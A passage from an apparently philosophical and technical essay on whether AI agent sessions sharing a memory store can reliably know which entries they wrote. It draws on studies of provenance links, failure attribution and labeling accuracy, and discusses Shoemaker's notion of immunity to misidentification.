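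- **Contradiction persistence:** conflicting entries stay in the store and nothing settles which is right.
- **Provenance collapse:** nobody can trace an entry to its origin.

Whenever session A reads "I refunded order 4417" with no author listed, it faces something like provenance collapse, because it can't tell from the entry who wrote it, even if the shop's developer could look that up.

To test provenance, Margalit and colleagues wrote 50 chains of four entries to the live service. Each chain described an invented technical fault, from the first observation to the final check, and each entry after the first gave the ID of the one before it. A program then followed the IDs back from the last entry in each chain. It recovered all 50 chains and found the right writer at every step.

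This shows that the service keeps the information it receives, but the test program supplied the links itself, so the result doesn't show that agents would provide that information. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that they were testing their own product.

When an agent connects to MemClaw with its own key, the service identifies the agent from the key and discards any identity that the agent's program sends. This would help session A, and it is safer than asking agents to sign their entries, since an agent could sign with the wrong name. But a label based on a key establishes only who wrote an entry. If session A mistakes B's refund for its own and writes "I refunded order 4417", the entry will be false even though the label correctly names A as its writer.

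Wang and colleagues surveyed memory systems and found that all of them give some support for recording what agents write and retrieve, but none fully supports handling conflicts or checking memories against evidence. The few programs that do so monitor the agent from outside and track which data influenced it during a run. This information is lost when the session ends, so it wouldn't help an agent asking later what it did on Monday. The survey also found few reports of records that would reveal tampering.

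### How entries lose their authors

Reassigning an entry can erase the record of who wrote it. MemClaw lets a sufficiently trusted agent reassign an entry to another agent. Margalit and colleagues checked that the entry's agent field then named the new agent, and their provenance test read the same field to identify the writer. If someone reassigned session B's line to session A, a program that relied on this field would identify A as the writer of "I refunded order 4417".

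Removing duplicates can also remove the record of who acted. MemClaw rejects a new entry that is too similar to an existing one, and in a test of contradictory entries it rejected 206 of 400. Suppose sessions A and B both refund order 4417 by mistake and write the same sentence about it. If MemClaw rejects the second entry, the store will show only one refund, by one session, and the other session will later find no record of its own.

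Agents often restate what they have read, which makes it hard to tell where a claim came from. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had teams of six agents read from and write to a shared store for six rounds. The store logged every entry that an agent retrieved, but not which of those entries a new claim repeated. Only the agents could supply that information, and they were instructed to declare any shared belief on which a claim rested. Agents running on Qwen3.5-9B made 78 claims in the main set of tests and declared no shared beliefs. Some of those claims may not have relied on the store, but the log can't show which.

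Agents running on Claude Opus 5 declared such a belief for 189 claims. When Li and colleagues stopped these agents from reading the store, their claims fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run. Most of their claims therefore depended on reading the store. If several sessions restate session B's line in this way, the store may contain five entries about one refund, each accurately labelled with a different writer.

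Merging entries can also make it unclear which writer did what. Li and colleagues also tested Mem0, a memory system that can merge a new entry into an existing one. When it received every claim the agents made, it merged 5% of them with Qwen3.5-9B, 39% with Claude Opus 5 and 86% with Llama-3.1-8B. Software could attach the names of all the original writers to a merged entry. But if "I checked the order and refunded it" were labeled "A and B", session A could not tell from the label which of them made the refund.

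Summaries leave things out as well. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 conflicts between figures in collections of business documents. Worker agents read the documents and reported to a lead agent, which wrote the final report. The workers came across both conflicting figures in 68.7% of cases, but both reached the lead in only 24.4%. The study measured lost figures, not lost authors' names, but a worker that leaves out a figure the lead needs could also leave out which session did what.

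### Keeping the links between entries

Software can avoid some of these losses by never merging entries. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory that stores each piece of text an agent writes as a separate entry, even if it repeats an earlier one. Links show who wrote each entry and which entries or documents it came from. If a summary draws on a note that draws on an untrustworthy document, the software can follow the links back to the document and give the summary less weight.

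In the shop, the merged sentence "I checked the order and refunded it" would link to two original notes, one by session A and one by session B. An agent that followed the links would learn that B wrote the note about the refund.

Wang and colleagues tested their system on 2,700 artificial tasks in which agents had to decide whether an action should go ahead. Their system succeeded in 94.96% of the tasks. A simpler system, which had similar labels on each entry but couldn't follow links between entries, succeeded in 74.67%. These figures are generous because any cautious response counts as a success when an action should not go ahead. Their system made exactly the right decision in 72.70% of tasks, and the simpler one did so in 46.41%.

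The linked system also did better when the information came from a poisoned source, one that somebody had deliberately corrupted. The simpler system wrongly allowed the action in 36.44% of these tasks, and the linked system never did. But the tasks came with accurate labels, the software cleared its memory after each task, and nobody asked an agent which acts were its own. The experiment therefore supports the design but doesn't show that it would solve session A's problem.

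Links to a claim's source help only if the source is labeled correctly. One rule that Li and colleagues tested admitted a claim to the shared store only if its source had an authoritative label. Under this rule, the agent that answered questions from the store gave a false answer in 6% to 9% of runs, but this rose to 70% when a reworded copy of a false claim carried the authoritative label.

A reader is unlikely to notice such a mistake. When the store held one false belief and no competing true one, the answering agent repeated the false belief in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. Like that agent, session A has no other source of information when it reads about Monday, so if the label on B's line wrongly named A, A would probably accept it.

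Provenance also can't show that a record is true. When Li and colleagues gave one rule perfect information about which sources had copied from which, it rejected every copy but still admitted 95% of false claims that had a second, independent source. Similarly, an accurate label on B's line would not reveal that B had only planned the refund.

### Finding out who caused a failure

Suppose session A mistakenly records that the customer has returned the goods, and session B then refunds the order. Anyone can see from accurate labels that B made the refund, but if the manager asks who caused the loss, the best answer may be A.

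In failure attribution, researchers give a model the full log of a failed task, with each step already labeled with the name of the agent that acted, and ask which agent caused the failure. To determine whether it caused a failure itself, a session would have to read the same log, so it would face much the same problem as an outside observer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, looked for the decisive error in a failed run, which is the earliest action whose correction would have made the run succeed. To find it, they replayed failed runs with one action corrected at a time. They also inserted mistakes into successful runs, so they knew the cause of any failure that followed. They then trained a small model on the results.

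On a benchmark of 127 failures, the model identified the right agent in about 64% of cases when it didn't have the correct solution to the task. It found the right step in 21% of the logs from a hand-built system and 37% of those from automatically built ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, found the right agent in about half of all cases.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why a model can score higher at identifying the agent responsible for a failure than at identifying the step. An agent may act many times in one log, so the model can blame the wrong step and still name the right agent. Similarly, an agent that read the log could correctly say "It was my fault" but for the wrong reason.

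In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a team of agents wrongly named "North" as the region where a company had sold the most infant formula. A small model attributed the error to the coding agent because that agent's program had failed at the sixth step. But the error came from the second step, when the web-search agent fetched a file with the wrong date.

The models in these tests are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so current models may do better. Later researchers still describe the problem as hard. In *VerifyMAS*, Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had models identify the kinds of error in a log before deciding which agent was responsible. They scored the results with F1, which falls when a model blames agents that made no error and when it misses agents that did. No method they tested scored above 65 out of 100 for naming the agents, or above about 12 for naming each agent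 together with its error.

According to *DCFA* (2026), existing methods often give shallow explanations and do worse on long logs. *CoLFA* (2026) notes that the relevant evidence is mixed in with much reasoning and activity by other agents. The difficulty is also partly in the question itself, because human annotators often disagree about the answer (*Who Broke the System?*, 2026). According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, provenance in general has a similar problem. Researchers have no agreed way to score a provenance record for accuracy, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a step depended on a document that the agent read but didn't need.

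Authorship labels can support "I refunded order 4417" much better than "I caused the loss". An agent that apologizes for a failure is usually claiming to have caused it.

### How much a label tells the reader

A worked example shows how much a label can help with the simpler claim. All the numbers in it are invented.

Four long-running sessions share a store and write to it equally often. One of them, whose earlier work is no longer in its context, finds an entry that reads "I did X" and tries to determine whether it wrote the entry. Its software compares the writer's ID with the reader's and labels the entry "you" if they seem to match. The label appears on 95% of the session's own entries and on 2% of the other sessions' entries.

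| What the session notices | How often its own entries have this | How often others' entries have this | Probability that the entry is its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the words "I did X" | Always | Always | 0.25 |
| A familiar style | 90% | 90% | 0.25 |
| The label "you" | 95% | 2% | 0.94 |
| No label | 5% | 98% | 0.02 |

The familiar style doesn't help because all four sessions write in it. The figure for the label comes from this calculation:

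(0.25 × 0.95) ÷ (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.02) = 0.2375 ÷ 0.2525 ≈ 0.94

If four sessions have each written 100 entries, then for any one session the software puts "you" on 95 of that session's own entries and on 6 of the 300 written by the others. So 95 of the 101 entries labelled "you" are the session's own.

The same software becomes less reliable as more sessions share the store. If twenty sessions have each written 100 entries, it labels 38 of the 1,900 entries by other sessions "you". Only 95 of the 133 entries labelled "you" are then the session's own, or about 71%. To return to 94%, the software would have to mislabel no more than about 0.3% of other sessions' entries.

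An average also doesn't show whether the mistakes are concentrated in one kind of entry. In the four-session example, 10 of the 101 labelled entries might be merged ones, and all 6 mistakes might be among them. The session could then fully trust the label on an original entry, but a merged entry with the same label would more likely be someone else's than its own.

### Reliability without immunity

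Suppose the authorship labels are reliable. A session reads in its instructions that it is session 17, and in the store that session 17 refunded order 4417. It concludes, "Session 17 did it, and I am session 17, so I did it." If both premises are true and the session has good reason to trust them, its conclusion can be knowledge. People know many things about themselves in this way, such as which hospital they were born in.

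But the conclusion depends on the agent identifying itself as the session in the record, and it can get this wrong even if the store is perfect. Suppose the shop's software accidentally starts two sessions with the same instructions, so both read that they are session 17. One makes the refund. The other reads the record and says, "I refunded the order." It has misidentified itself as the session that made the refund, which is the mistake that immunity would rule out.

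The label "you" still depends on an identification, but the software now makes it by comparing the two IDs, so the session no longer needs to know its own number. If the software gets the comparison wrong, session A can still learn from the entry that someone made a refund but be wrong about who made it.

Labels that never failed would prevent misidentification, and someone might argue that this is all de facto immunity requires. But a session that relied on them would still have to check whose action each record describes, just as a cloakroom attendant who has never handed back the wrong coat still has to match every ticket to a coat. By contrast, Shoemaker thought that people never have to check whose past they are recalling.

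Claims about past actions can also have immunity without being reliable. An agent that alone writes to its store might often record refunds it has only planned. It would never claim another agent's refund as its own, but many of its claims would be false. The shop's manager would do better with an agent that relied on accurate labels, even though that agent's claims would lack immunity.

Immunity would make a claim independent of evidence about the software. A claim based on labels depends on that evidence, so if the manager discovers a fault in the labels, session A has to withdraw "I refunded the order" until somebody checks. On the view that Coliva and Wright defend, an agent without labels may take for granted that it wrote the line. A label turns this assumption into a stated reason that other people can inspect and correct.

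If "I" refers to the whole assistant, an authorship label only has to show that the writer was one of the shop's sessions and not an employee or the courier's agent. The auditor who wants to know why the refund went through will still need the ID of the particular session.

### A store that nobody else can write to

A defender of machine memory could reply that the developer should give each session a store that no other process can write to. This could restore de facto immunity on Shoemaker's account, though not on the testimony view.

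The developer would have to exclude not only other sessions but also employees, consolidation processes and any text the agent copies in from outside. The session must also not receive entries from anyone else's store, and software can fail to prevent this. Margalit and colleagues found that an agent that should have been limited to its own group's memories could fetch another group's entry if it had the entry's ID. The service had identified the agent correctly but then ignored its identity. After a fix the next day, the service refused all 36 such requests in a new test.

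A strictly private store would also defeat most of the purpose of memory stores. Developers want later sessions to read what earlier ones wrote, but a later session wrote none of it. A store that belongs to one session is useless once that session ends. Until then, it can only help a long-running session recover something that has dropped out of its context, such as a refund it issued that morning.

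Wang and colleagues compared a simple store shared by all the agents with separate stores for each agent, which gives a rough idea of how much agents lose by having separate stores. In tasks where the right decision was to go ahead, agents succeeded 88.78% of the time with the shared store, 86.00% with separate stores and 84.33% with no memory. Across all tasks, separate stores were slightly safer, with agents taking an action they shouldn't have in 25.59% of tasks, compared with 28.37% for the shared store. These differences are small and come from a single run with a small model. Each task also involved only four agents that acted once each, so they had little time to learn from one another, and agents that work together for months could lose much more by having separate stores.

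In the extreme case tested by Li and colleagues, agents kept everything private, and the agent that answered questions from the shared store could answer none of them. This follows from the design, since that agent had no other source, but session A would be in the same position on Tuesday if it had only a private store. It would never see the note about Monday's refund, so the note could not lead it to claim wrongly that it had issued the refund. It would also have nothing to tell the customer, and it might refund the order a second time.

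One compromise is to give each session its own folder, which other sessions can read but not change. Session A could still read a preference that session B noted, but only B could add first-person statements to B's folder. Any process that merges notes would have to save the results elsewhere and link them to the originals.

This keeps most of the shared learning, but it brings back part of the original problem. Once session A reads folders besides its own, it must track which folder each line came from. If the software later summarises A's context and keeps "I refunded order 4417" without the folder's name, the line no longer shows which session wrote it.
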